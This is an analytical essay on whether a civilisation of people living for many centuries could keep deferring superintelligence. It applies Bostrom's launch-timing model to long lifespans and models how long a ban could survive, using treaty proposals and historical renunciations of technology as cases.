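# Can a long-lived civilisation coordinate to defer superintelligence indefinitely?

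## What deferring superintelligence indefinitely would mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive tasks. Many researchers think it could come soon and could cause human extinction, and since 2023 scientists, campaigners and a few politicians have asked governments to postpone or forbid it. Their proposals mostly concern the next few years or decades, and people who will nearly all be dead within a century. A less familiar question is whether a technologically advanced civilisation whose members live for many centuries could agree never to build superintelligence, or to defer it indefinitely, and what would keep that choice stable.

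Long life might affect whether a civilisation can keep deferring superintelligence, because it changes what people lose by waiting. Someone with forty years left has a strong personal reason to want superintelligence soon, since it might produce the medicine that saves them, while someone who expects to live another thousand years loses much less by waiting fifty. The pressure to build it should therefore ease. But the longer-lived person would also have to keep supporting the ban, and would still be alive if it failed in its fifth century.

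### Superintelligence and AGI

The definition above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in the survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). This definition is adequate for an argument but hard to enforce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a halt. They define superintelligence operationally as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so they also presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build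 superintelligence.

The main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP for any training run, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that much. In practice, then, a ban on superintelligence means banning training runs that might lead to it, including those that would produce far less capable systems.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all cognitive tasks about as well as a human. It may come before superintelligence, and some people in the industry think it has more or less arrived. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A civilisation could in principle build AGI and stop there. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be safe, because AGI that can do AI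 research might quickly develop superintelligence. They want development to halt before such systems exist. How much a civilisation gives up by deferring superintelligence depends a good deal on whether it can safely stop at AGI.

### Pauses, conditional bans and renunciation

Deferral here means a collective decision not to build superintelligence for now, whatever its legal form. People in this debate often use "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably, but the differences between them become large over centuries.

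A pause in the strict sense has an end date. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives an example. If American and Chinese projects were level as dangerous systems came near, the two governments might suspend large training runs for a finite period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest AI centres stood idle, and then let them resume. The best-known call for a pause set a minimum length and a condition for resuming, but no end date. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, as Fortune (2023) reported. The signatories also wanted labs to develop more powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive, but the labs carried on without pausing.

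A conditional ban names the conditions under which governments would lift it. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that circulated the 2023 letter, published the model case on 22 October 2025 (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025). The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the full text, which is one sentence. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", and it sets no date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures.

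Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for ending the ban in their treaty. These include years of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Whoever decides when the world has met these conditions has more say over how long the ban lasts than the people who drafted it.

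Permanent renunciation means never building superintelligence, even if people later learn how to make it safe. Until recently, only campaigners asked for this. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to ban AGI permanently. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI. Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

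Most of the confusion comes from the word "indefinite", which means having no fixed end date and so fits both the conditional ban and permanent renunciation. Article XV of the MIRI draft, for example, provides for "unlimited duration", but its drafters hope that the world will one day meet the conditions and lift the restrictions. They also point out that treaties without an expiry date often end anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles for an unlimited time, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

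A temporary moratorium can also lead to a permanent ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on its plans to keep nuclear plants running longer, and within months parliament voted to phase out nuclear power. Bostrom lists among the dangers of an AI pause that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". The legal text of a deferral is therefore weak evidence of how long it will last.

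### Lives of a thousand years

To reason about very long lives it helps to have the hazard rate, the chance per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. The something can be a death, the extinction of a species or the failure of a treaty. If the hazard rate $h$ never changes, the average wait is simply

$$\text{expected time} = \frac{1}{h}$$

The reason is the same as with dice. Each throw has a one in six chance of being a six, so a player waits six more throws for one on average, even after ten throws without a six. When the event is a person's death, the expected time until it happens is life expectancy.

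Unlike the odds on a die, a person's yearly risk of death climbs steeply with age. Radical life extension is medicine that would stop this climb and hold the risk near that of a healthy young adult. Bostrom puts that risk at 0.05 to 0.08% a year for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, with most of the deaths due to external causes such as accidents. At a constant 0.07%, remaining life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. It would be 1,250 years at 0.08% and 2,000 at 0.05%.

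At a constant 0.07% annual risk of death, people live 1,400 years on average, but only a little over a third live longer than that. The chance of surviving any given century is about 93%, half of any group will have died after roughly 990 years, and about 3% reach 5,000. For comparison, Bostrom takes the average person now alive to have about 40 years left, which corresponds to a constant 2.5% annual risk of death.

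The 0.07% annual risk of death is based on ordinary years in rich countries and excludes catastrophes that kill everyone at once. If such a catastrophe had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, life expectancy would drop from 1,400 years to about 590, however good the medicine. People with very long lives would have a personal stake in risks that most people today can regard as a problem for their descendants. The ban failing is one of those risks. If the ban had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would last a century on average, and a typical member of this civilisation would see it fail and then live with the consequences for a very long time.

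This thought experiment reverses the order of events in Bostrom's paper, where people would gain the 1,400 years of life only after superintelligence was built successfully and developed rejuvenation medicine. Here, people already have the long lives and must decide whether they would still risk building superintelligence. Bostrom does consider the possibility that effective anti-ageing therapies might come first, from weaker or more specialised AI or from medical research independent of AI, and he finds this more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. He does not expect death rates to fall rapidly just before AGI, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. If death rates did fall that way, he thinks the best date for launching AGI could move "considerably" later.

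### Existing answers

Most of those who have taken a position had people with ordinary lifespans in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but say it could not last for ever. On the page *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* in the book's online supplement, they write that researchers would probably find much cheaper methods eventually, or someone would get round the ban, and they think it should not be permanent in any case. Some opponents of a long pause argue that only something like a world police state could sustain one for more than a few decades. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI would make extremely stable institutions feasible. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, and would leave humanity as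 a whole to decide whether to go further once it has the science and governance to do so safely. Bostrom objects to a permanent ban because it would forfeit the "immense promise" of superintelligence.

These answers address two different questions: whether a permanent ban is feasible and whether it is desirable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address feasibility, and someone could accept their whole argument and still think a permanent ban a terrible idea. Bostrom's objection concerns desirability, and it would stand even if enforcement were easy. Yudkowsky and Soares make claims of both kinds, which need separate assessment. It is quite possible that they are right that a permanent ban would be a poor choice and wrong that it must eventually fail.

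Two of the proposals are also hard to combine. If AGI is what makes institutions stable enough to enforce a ban for thousands of years, then a treaty like MIRI's, which stops development before AGI that can do AI research, rules out the best tool for making the ban last. But a civilisation that allows AGI in order to enforce the ban brings itself much closer to superintelligence.

### What a lasting deferral needs

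A lasting deferral has to meet four requirements, whatever its legal form. Most of the disagreement above is about whether a given requirement can be met for long.

Superintelligence can be deferred indefinitely only if people continue to want that. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, can amend the treaty by consensus, and all parties meet every three years to review it. Over 1,400 years there would be more than 460 review conferences, and at each a majority tired of waiting could push to abandon the treaty.

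Deferring superintelligence indefinitely would mean that no party believes it would gain by breaking the agreement, since governments act on their beliefs. Scher and colleagues think everybody would lose a race to superintelligence, so any state tempted to defect (to build superintelligence, or try to, in breach of the agreement) is mistaken. They still plan for states that make this mistake.

Others have to discover breaches and stop them before a system is finished. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived the arrival of nuclear weapons in India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and most people still count it a partial success. A ban on superintelligence cannot partly succeed in this way, because a single finished system ends the deferral for everyone. The MIRI draft therefore sets severe terms, giving a government 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and allowing sabotage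 and military strikes as a last resort.

These three can partly substitute for one another. Inspectors have little to do if hardly anyone wants to build superintelligence, and it matters less that some people still want to build it if inspectors catch every attempt.

The fourth requirement is that the arrangement outlive the institutions that made it, and nothing obvious would compensate for failing to meet it. The MIRI draft depends on the governments of the United States, which is 250 years old, and the People's Republic of China, which is 77. One lifetime in the civilisation imagined here is fourteen centuries. Fourteen centuries ago, the Tang dynasty had held power in China for eight years.

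## How longer lives change the reasons to wait

People will want to keep deferring superintelligence for as long as ending the deferral looks worse to them than continuing it, and that comparison depends heavily on how long they expect to live. Bostrom's paper on timing expresses the comparison in formulas. He had people with about 40 years left in mind, but the yearly risk of death is a variable, so we can apply the formulas to people with 1,400 years left by changing that one number.

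He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. That is a narrow basis for a decision about the whole species. But it suits the question of whether a ban would keep its support, because only living people can support a ban, and they care a great deal about their own survival.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. If nobody ever launches it, people live another 40 years on average. A successful launch gives them 1,400 years and a failed one kills everybody at once. Launch risk is the probability of failure. If it is $x$, launching increases life expectancy when

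$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140. This is why Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, who will die fairly soon without it.

The general rule also allows for the quality of life. Let $m_0$ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and $m_1$ the risk after a successful one, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

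$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Suppose that quality of life stays the same but people already have more years ahead of them. The highest risk worth taking is 50% if they have 700 years left, 7% if they have 1,300, and zero if they have 1,400. Someone with 1,400 years left, unlike the heart patient, is healthy and is being offered an operation that might kill them and cannot make them live longer.

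Long life removes the medical reason for launching superintelligence but leaves all the others, including the chance that it might make life better. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, people with 1,400 years ahead of them would gain from launching at any risk below 50%. If it were ten times as good, they would gain at any risk below 90%. These are very high risks to accept, and they assume a choice between launching now and never launching. Long-lived people would hardly ever face that choice, since they can nearly always wait for better odds.

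### Choosing a date

Bostrom's timing model lets people wait. He assumes that safety research lowers the launch risk by a steady proportion each year, so that a launch at time $t$ fails with probability $p_0e^{-rt}$, where $p_0$ is the risk today and $r$ the rate at which it falls. The number of years that people can expect to live is then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

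The fraction on the left counts the years before the launch, allowing for the people who die in the meantime. Everything to the right of the plus sign is life after the launch. It multiplies a person's chance of still being alive on the day, $e^{-m_0t}$, by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the $1/m_1$ years that follow if it does. Life expectancy is highest at

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

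and if the expression in the large brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

The formula is easier to understand as a threshold. It amounts to waiting until the launch risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

and then going ahead. A high risk of death before the launch raises the threshold, because every year of waiting kills people who would have benefited. Fast safety progress lowers it, because another year then buys a lot of safety. Progress can also be so fast that there is soon little left to wait for. At a starting risk of 20%, Bostrom's best date is immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, in 2.6 years if it falls by 50%, and in less than ten months if it falls by 99%.

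If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its value each year, to 19% after one year and about 18% after two, then $r$ is about 0.051. For people with 40 years left, the threshold is 32%. The risk is already below that, so they should launch at once and can expect 1,120 more years of life. Waiting ten years would lower the launch risk to 12% but shorten their life expectancy by about 150 years, because more than a fifth of them would die before the launch.

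### When people already have the years

Longer lives change that answer. The table varies only how long people would live without superintelligence. It keeps the same launch risk, which starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, and still assumes that success gives everyone 1,400 years of life. The figures follow from Bostrom's formula but are not in his paper.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Launch when the risk falls to | Best wait |
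|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32% | none |
| 100 | 15% | 5 years |
| 200 | 7.6% | 19 years |
| 500 | 2.4% | 41 years |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 70 years |
| 1,300 | 0.1% | 102 years |
| 1,399 | 0.001% | 193 years |
| 1,400 | never | no end |

As $m_0$ falls towards $m_1$, the gain in life from launching shrinks to zero and the best wait goes to infinity, but very slowly. People with a life expectancy one year short of the full 1,400 should wait about two centuries, and the best wait is infinite only when $m_0$ and $m_1$ are exactly equal. Two centuries is only a seventh of one of these lives, though it is a very long deferral by the standards of any existing proposal.

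After a long delay, waiting longer also gains very little. People with 1,400 years ahead of them could expect to live 1,379 years if they launched superintelligence after fifty years, about 1,398.5 if they launched after a hundred, and the full 1,400 if they never launched it. Never launching therefore adds only about eighteen months of life compared with launching in a century, and almost any other benefit of superintelligence would outweigh that.

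That result assumes safety research keeps succeeding for a hundred years. If the launch risk stopped falling at 1%, launching would reduce these people's life expectancy by roughly 14 years, and they would need a better reason to do it.

One such reason is an outside danger that superintelligence could remove. Suppose again that some other catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone. If a successful launch ended that danger, the best wait would be 46 years instead of for ever. Radical life extension makes people safe only as individuals. In a discussion under the online version of his paper, Bostrom wrote that existing people would do best with a much slower and more cautious pace if they could become both individually and collectively safe.

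Superintelligence might also give them far more than 1,400 years. Bostrom calls his figure conservative, since people might copy their minds into computers and keep backups. Even if success meant living for ever, people who already had 1,400 years would still do best to wait about 52 years in this example, because the launch risk falls much faster than they die.

### A better life, and impatience

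So far a year of life has counted the same whenever it comes and however good it is. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions by adding quality weights $q_0$ and $q_1$ and a discount rate $\rho$. The discount rate measures how much less people care about a year of life for each year that it lies in the future. It reflects only impatience, because $m_0$ already includes the chance of dying before the good things arrive.

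If people have the same long lives with or without superintelligence, so that $m_0$ and $m_1$ are both equal to $m$, his formula for the threshold reduces to

$$p^*=\left(1-\frac{q_0}{q_1}\right)\frac{m+\rho}{m+\rho+r}$$

The bracketed term measures how much better life would be after a launch. If life would be no better, the threshold is zero and people should wait forever, however impatient they are. The next table shows the best waiting times for people with 1,400-year lives, again assuming a 20% launch risk that falls by 5% a year.

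| Quality of life after a launch | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | no end | no end | no end |
| 10% better | 99 years | 44 years | 35 years |
| Twice as good | 66 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| Ten times as good | 54 years | none | none |

People with 40 years left should launch at once in all twelve cases. Longer lives therefore make a difference, but how much depends on two non-medical factors, how good life is after superintelligence and how heavily people discount the future. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, patient people should wait 66 years, until the risk is down to 0.7%. People who discount the future at 3% should wait 15 months and then accept an almost 19% risk of losing everything, including more than a thousand years of healthy life.

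They accept it because they discount the future at 3% a year, so they hardly care about most of those years. A year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, and one five centuries away counts for practically nothing. After discounting, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years and a 40-year life about 18, so the long life is less than twice as valuable despite being 35 times as long. Someone who discounts the future this heavily has little reason to act as though they will live for centuries.

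Discounting the future can delay or hasten the launch of superintelligence, depending on what people stand to gain. If the only benefit is a longer life, as in Bostrom's basic model of present-day people, discounting delays the launch, because the risk of dying is immediate while the extra centuries come much later. If the benefit is a better life that could start right away, discounting brings the launch forward. Long-lived people already have the extra centuries, so for them discounting can only hasten the launch.

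This is why Bostrom remarks that launching without an extremely long delay could still be best "even if people stopped dying altogether". For this to hold, life after the launch must be significantly better, people must discount the future to some extent, and safety must keep improving. The example supports his claim. If nobody ever died and life after superintelligence were twice as good, people with a 1.5% discount rate should wait 11 years, compared with 10 years for people who live 1,400 years.

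It matters a great deal whether people who expect longer lives would also be more patient. Evidence about ordinary people is hard to apply because their choices reflect both impatience and the risk of dying. Someone who would rather have 100 dollars now than 103 next year may be impatient, or may doubt that they will live to collect the money. Suppose people with 40 years left are observed to discount the future at 3% a year, and that this rate already includes their 2.5% yearly risk of death. Their impatience alone would then account for 0.5%. If life after the launch were twice as good, a long-lived population with the same impatience should wait 27 years instead of one.

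Even a perfect measurement in people today would not settle the question, because nobody has yet had good medical grounds to expect a thousand years of life. A difference in patience between people who expect to reach 75 and people who expect to reach 95 would be weak evidence about people who expect to reach 1,400. People who live that long might learn to plan over centuries. But impatience may be mostly a part of human psychology that longer lives would not change, in which case the waits in the right-hand column are the realistic ones.

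### Bostrom's results for a world without ageing

Bostrom modelled a similar case, in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available, so a launch no longer offers longer life. His model is more elaborate than the one above. He assumed that life after a launch is twice as good, that people are somewhat averse to risk, and that safety research advances at an uneven rate.

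He expects progress on safety to speed up once researchers have a real system to study. In his first scenario, AGI is available from the start. Researchers then cut the launch risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. From then on, the risk falls by 2% a year.

| Launch risk at the start | 40-year lives, 3% discounting | 1,400-year lives, 3% discounting | 1,400-year lives, 1.5% discounting |
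|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 26.4 years | 43.0 years |

Waits of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because safety progress slows at those points. The longest wait in any of Bostrom's eight scenarios is 43 years, and it requires both a low discount rate and an initial launch risk of 99%. He describes the delays at a 3% discount rate as longer, "but not dramatically so", and gives two reasons: the largest safety gains come early, and the discount rate far exceeds the risk of death. For people with 1,400-year lives, the discount rate is about forty times the yearly risk of death.

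The early safety gains would not be available under a strict ban, because they come from experimenting on AGI, and a treaty like MIRI's stops development before that point. Bostrom assumes that before AGI exists, researchers reduce the launch risk by 5 or 10% a year. That is closer to the steady progress in the earlier example, and it makes a longer wait worthwhile. So if a civilisation wants to launch safely one day and trusts itself to stop at AGI, it has a reason to build AGI first and pause afterwards, which is what Bostrom recommends ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

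A credible announcement of radical life extension could strengthen support for a ban years before anyone received the treatment. Bostrom argues that if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch of superintelligence by fifty years, since most of them would still be alive at the end. He estimates that their risk of dying during those fifty years would be lower than the risk people now face over ten.

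### Wealth and the price of a life-year

A civilisation with this kind of medicine would probably also be rich, and economists have studied how wealth changes the risks people will take. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Charles Jones note that each extra unit of consumption adds less to a person's well-being than the last, whereas extra years of life do not lose value in this way. As Bostrom summarises their argument, richer societies therefore spend a growing share of their income on staying alive.

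A simple formula shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a year of consumption $c$ gives well-being of $b-1/c$, which rises with consumption but always stays below $b$. A person would then give up roughly $bc^2-c$ units of consumption for one more year of life. If $b$ is 1, someone who consumes 10 units a year values an extra year at 90 units, or nine years' consumption. At 20 units a year, they value it at 380 units, or nineteen years' consumption.

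Rich people with long lives have unusually much to lose, but on this account they also have less to gain. If more consumption hardly improves their lives, any rise in living standards from superintelligence is worth little to them, and the realistic row in the table of waits may be "10% better" rather than "ten times as good". Bostrom expects the improvement to be immense. He may be right if superintelligence offers things that no amount of present wealth can buy, but extra wealth alone would not improve their lives that much.

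Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In its model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year it runs. Bostrom reports that the best running time is highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that the planner will tolerate a much greater total risk if the AI also reduces mortality.

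In both Jones's and Bostrom's models, lower mortality is a main reason to gamble on superintelligence. A long-lived civilisation already has low mortality, so it would gain mostly growth, which does not justify much risk of extinction for people to whom extra consumption is worth little. The figures from the two models are not comparable, because Jones's planner runs a continuing risk while Bostrom's people face the risk of a single launch.

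### Objections to the model

A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper pointed out that he works through eight scenarios for safety progress but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom admits in the paper that longer lives could delay the best launch date considerably. He replied, without giving an estimate, that longevity research had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

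The omission matters a good deal for people alive today. A 10% chance that they would get 1,400-year lives without superintelligence reduces the highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never case from 97% to 87%, and a 50% chance reduces it to 49%. The objection does not apply to a civilisation that already has long lives, and the only remaining doubt is whether such a civilisation could arise before superintelligence.

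The 97% figure has drawn the harshest response. Bostrom notes that his launch risk can also represent the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Another commenter pointed out that the model therefore does not distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He added that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance.

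A critic might give that last distinction little weight, since launching a superintelligence is also something that people do. Bostrom is more convincing about the simple model, because the 97% figure depends almost entirely on valuing the fourteenth century of life as highly as the next decade. A 3% discount rate alone lowers it to 44%, whereas the risk aversion he takes from health economics would on its own lower it only to about 93%.

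Under Bostrom's fuller models, people should still launch at risks that many would refuse. In one example, people are risk-averse, have a 3% discount rate and would find life twice as good after the launch. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should go ahead when it is still about 21%. Patient long-lived people could wait until the danger had almost gone, but the conclusion would still apply to those as impatient as the people in his standard case.

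Other critics think that death is the wrong measure of failure. A short commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, lists outcomes worse than extinction among the main gaps in Bostrom's treatment, and suggests that the public would think of them as a permanent victory for its political enemies. A very long life is worth less to someone who might have to spend it under such a regime. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as success would be good, the limit in the now-or-never case would fall from 97% to 49%.

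The most basic complaint is that other things matter besides existing people, even to those people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences, including the wish that humanity continue. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

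Bostrom said in his paper that he was leaving future generations for later work. In the discussion that followed, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that he sees it as one component of a more plausible moral view. He answered a similar complaint about who should decide by saying that one can work out what a choice would do for people without settling who ought to make it.

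Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the wait. One commenter reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a launch risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the wait for people with present lifespans grew from eight months to eleven years, and they could still expect about 1,008 years of life. Under this assumption, no combination of risk and progress in Bostrom's basic table favoured an immediate launch.

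Long-lived people would need less altruism than we would to reach the same result. With lifespans like ours, the next fourteen centuries would contain more than forty generations. The person-affecting view gives no weight to their interests because they do not exist yet. In a long-lived civilisation, many of the people who would live through those centuries have already been born and can vote.

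## How long a ban can last

Long-lived people may have good reasons to defer superintelligence for a century or two, but they would also have to prevent anyone from building it even once in that time. Even a tiny yearly chance of failure adds up over centuries, and hardly any prohibition on a technology has lasted a hundred years without somebody breaking it.

### Adding up the yearly risk

Let $\lambda(t)$ be the hazard rate of a ban that has already lasted $t$ years. The chance that it survives for $T$ years is

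$$S(T)=\exp\left(-\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

The integral is the sum of the hazard over all the years so far. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the sum reaches 1 after 1,000 years, and the ban has a 37% chance of lasting that long. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 0.005%. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the hazard would have to be about 1 in 14,400 a year. For a 95% chance of lasting the next 1,400 years, one average lifetime in this civilisation, it would have to be about 1 in 27,000 a year.

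The risks from separate dangers add up. A government might repeal the ban, somebody might build superintelligence in secret, or the institutions that enforce the ban might collapse. If each had a 0.05% chance of happening in any year, the ban would have a 22% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and removing one danger completely would only raise that to 37%. The risk also grows with the number of possible builders. If a hundred organisations each have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the combined risk is about 0.1% a year.

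Whether a ban lasts depends mostly on whether it survives crises, because a few short periods of high risk can account for most of the total risk. Suppose the hazard is 0.01% a year in normal times but rises to 2% a year during one decade of war or upheaval each century. If every year were normal, the ban would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. With the crises, its chance is about 12%.

### Lasting for ever

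A permanent ban is even harder to sustain. It has some chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard, summed over all future time, is finite. A constant hazard, however small, adds the same amount every year, so the total grows without limit. The hazard therefore has to fall fast enough as the ban gets older to keep the total finite.

The table shows three bans that all start with a 1% yearly risk. The risk stays constant for one ban and falls roughly as $1/t$ and $1/t^2$ for the other two (the exact formulas are $1/(100+t)$ and $100/(100+t)^2$).

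| Yearly risk | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero | zero |
| Falls as $1/t$ | 50% | 9% | 1% | zero |
| Falls as $1/t^2$ | 61% | 40% | 37% | 37% |

When the hazard falls as $1/t$, each tenfold stretch of time adds about the same amount to the total hazard. The years from 1,000 to 10,000, for example, add about as much as the years from 100 to 1,000. The total grows without limit, so the ban is certain to fail eventually. When the hazard falls as $1/t^2$, each tenfold stretch adds only about a tenth as much as the one before. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and a ban that lasts through them will probably never fail.

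That condition is demanding, because the yearly risk has to fall a hundredfold each time the ban's age grows tenfold, forever. A ban might well become safer for a while as people get used to it, but it is hard to see what would keep reducing the risk after that, unless machines or a world authority enforced the ban.

### Does age make a ban safer?

Under the Lindy effect, the longer some things have lasted, the longer they are likely to continue. For example, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably stay in print longer than one that has been in print for three. Supporters of an old ban might find this reassuring. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) works out the conditions under which the effect arises.

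A falling hazard produces the effect, as one would expect. Ord's more surprising result is that a constant hazard can produce it too, if nobody knows how large that hazard is. Suppose it could be anything between zero and some maximum $K$, with every value equally likely. The chance of surviving for $t$ years is then the average over all the possibilities,

$$S(t)=\frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt}$$

which for large $t$ is close to $1/(Kt)$. If $K$ is 1% a year, the ban has a 10% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 1% chance of lasting 10,000. Had people known for certain that the hazard was 0.5%, the middle of the range, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would have been only 0.7%. Uncertainty helps because a few of the possible bans are very safe, and those are the ones that survive.

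But a ban of this sort does not get safer as it ages. People in its five hundredth year have better evidence that they live under a robust one. As Ord puts it, this change is "in the observer, not in the object being observed". If the true hazard was 0.1% at the beginning, it is still 0.1% five centuries later.

The Lindy effect also depends on whether the hazard could be very close to zero. Ord shows that the effect fades with time if people know the hazard exceeds some minimum. In the example, ruling out hazards below 0.1% a year cuts the chance of lasting 1,000 years from 10% to 4%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years from 1% to about one in two million.

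A hazard that grows exponentially removes the effect. Ord suggests this may be why people do not display it, since their yearly risk of death rises exponentially in later life. The risk of a ban on superintelligence failing could easily grow in the same way, because the cost of computation has fallen by a fairly steady percentage a year for decades. Suppose a ban's yearly risk of failure starts at 1 in 100,000 and doubles every fifty years as building superintelligence gets cheaper. The ban has an 83% chance of lasting 400 years, a 48% chance of lasting 500 and a 5% chance of lasting 600. If it reached year 400, its citizens would be wrong to treat its excellent record as evidence that it would last much longer.

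Support for a ban might instead drift up and down at random, with the ban failing once support drops below some minimum. In a model that Ord takes from the writer Nassim Taleb, anything that fails this way has an even chance, at any age, of lasting at least another three times that age. It still fails eventually, because this kind of random drift always reaches the minimum.

If we know only a thing's age, we can estimate how much longer it will last with a rule from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. The rule gives an even chance that its remaining life will be between a third of its present age and three times that age. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, Gott used the rule to get a range of roughly 3 to 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years later. For a treaty that has lasted fifty years, the range would be about 17 to 150 more years. Ord warns that the estimate has to change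 as soon as we know anything else, and we know more about bans on technology than their age.

### Technologies that people have given up

The longest case usually cited is Japan's retreat from firearms. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country, they put gunmaking under central control in the early 1600s and then ordered fewer and fewer guns. The restraint lasted about 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan hurried to rearm.

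Under the shoguns, Japan gave up the large-scale use and improvement of guns in war. The popular account that it gave up guns entirely is wrong. Lords kept arsenals, farmers used guns to protect their crops from animals, and in some domains villagers had more guns than the samurai did. The shoguns could limit guns in this way because they had no serious rival at home and no enemy about to invade. The arrangement ended when a foreign power that had never agreed to it arrived with better weapons.

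A shorter, conditional pause on some genetic research ended when its organisers thought they had met the conditions. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. They worried, for instance, about bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses. They had no legal power, but researchers seem to have complied. About seven months later, in February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work go ahead. By 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

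The moratorium on nuclear tests that began in November 1958 lasted 34 months. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. France had not joined and tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and within two months it had set off the most powerful bomb in history.

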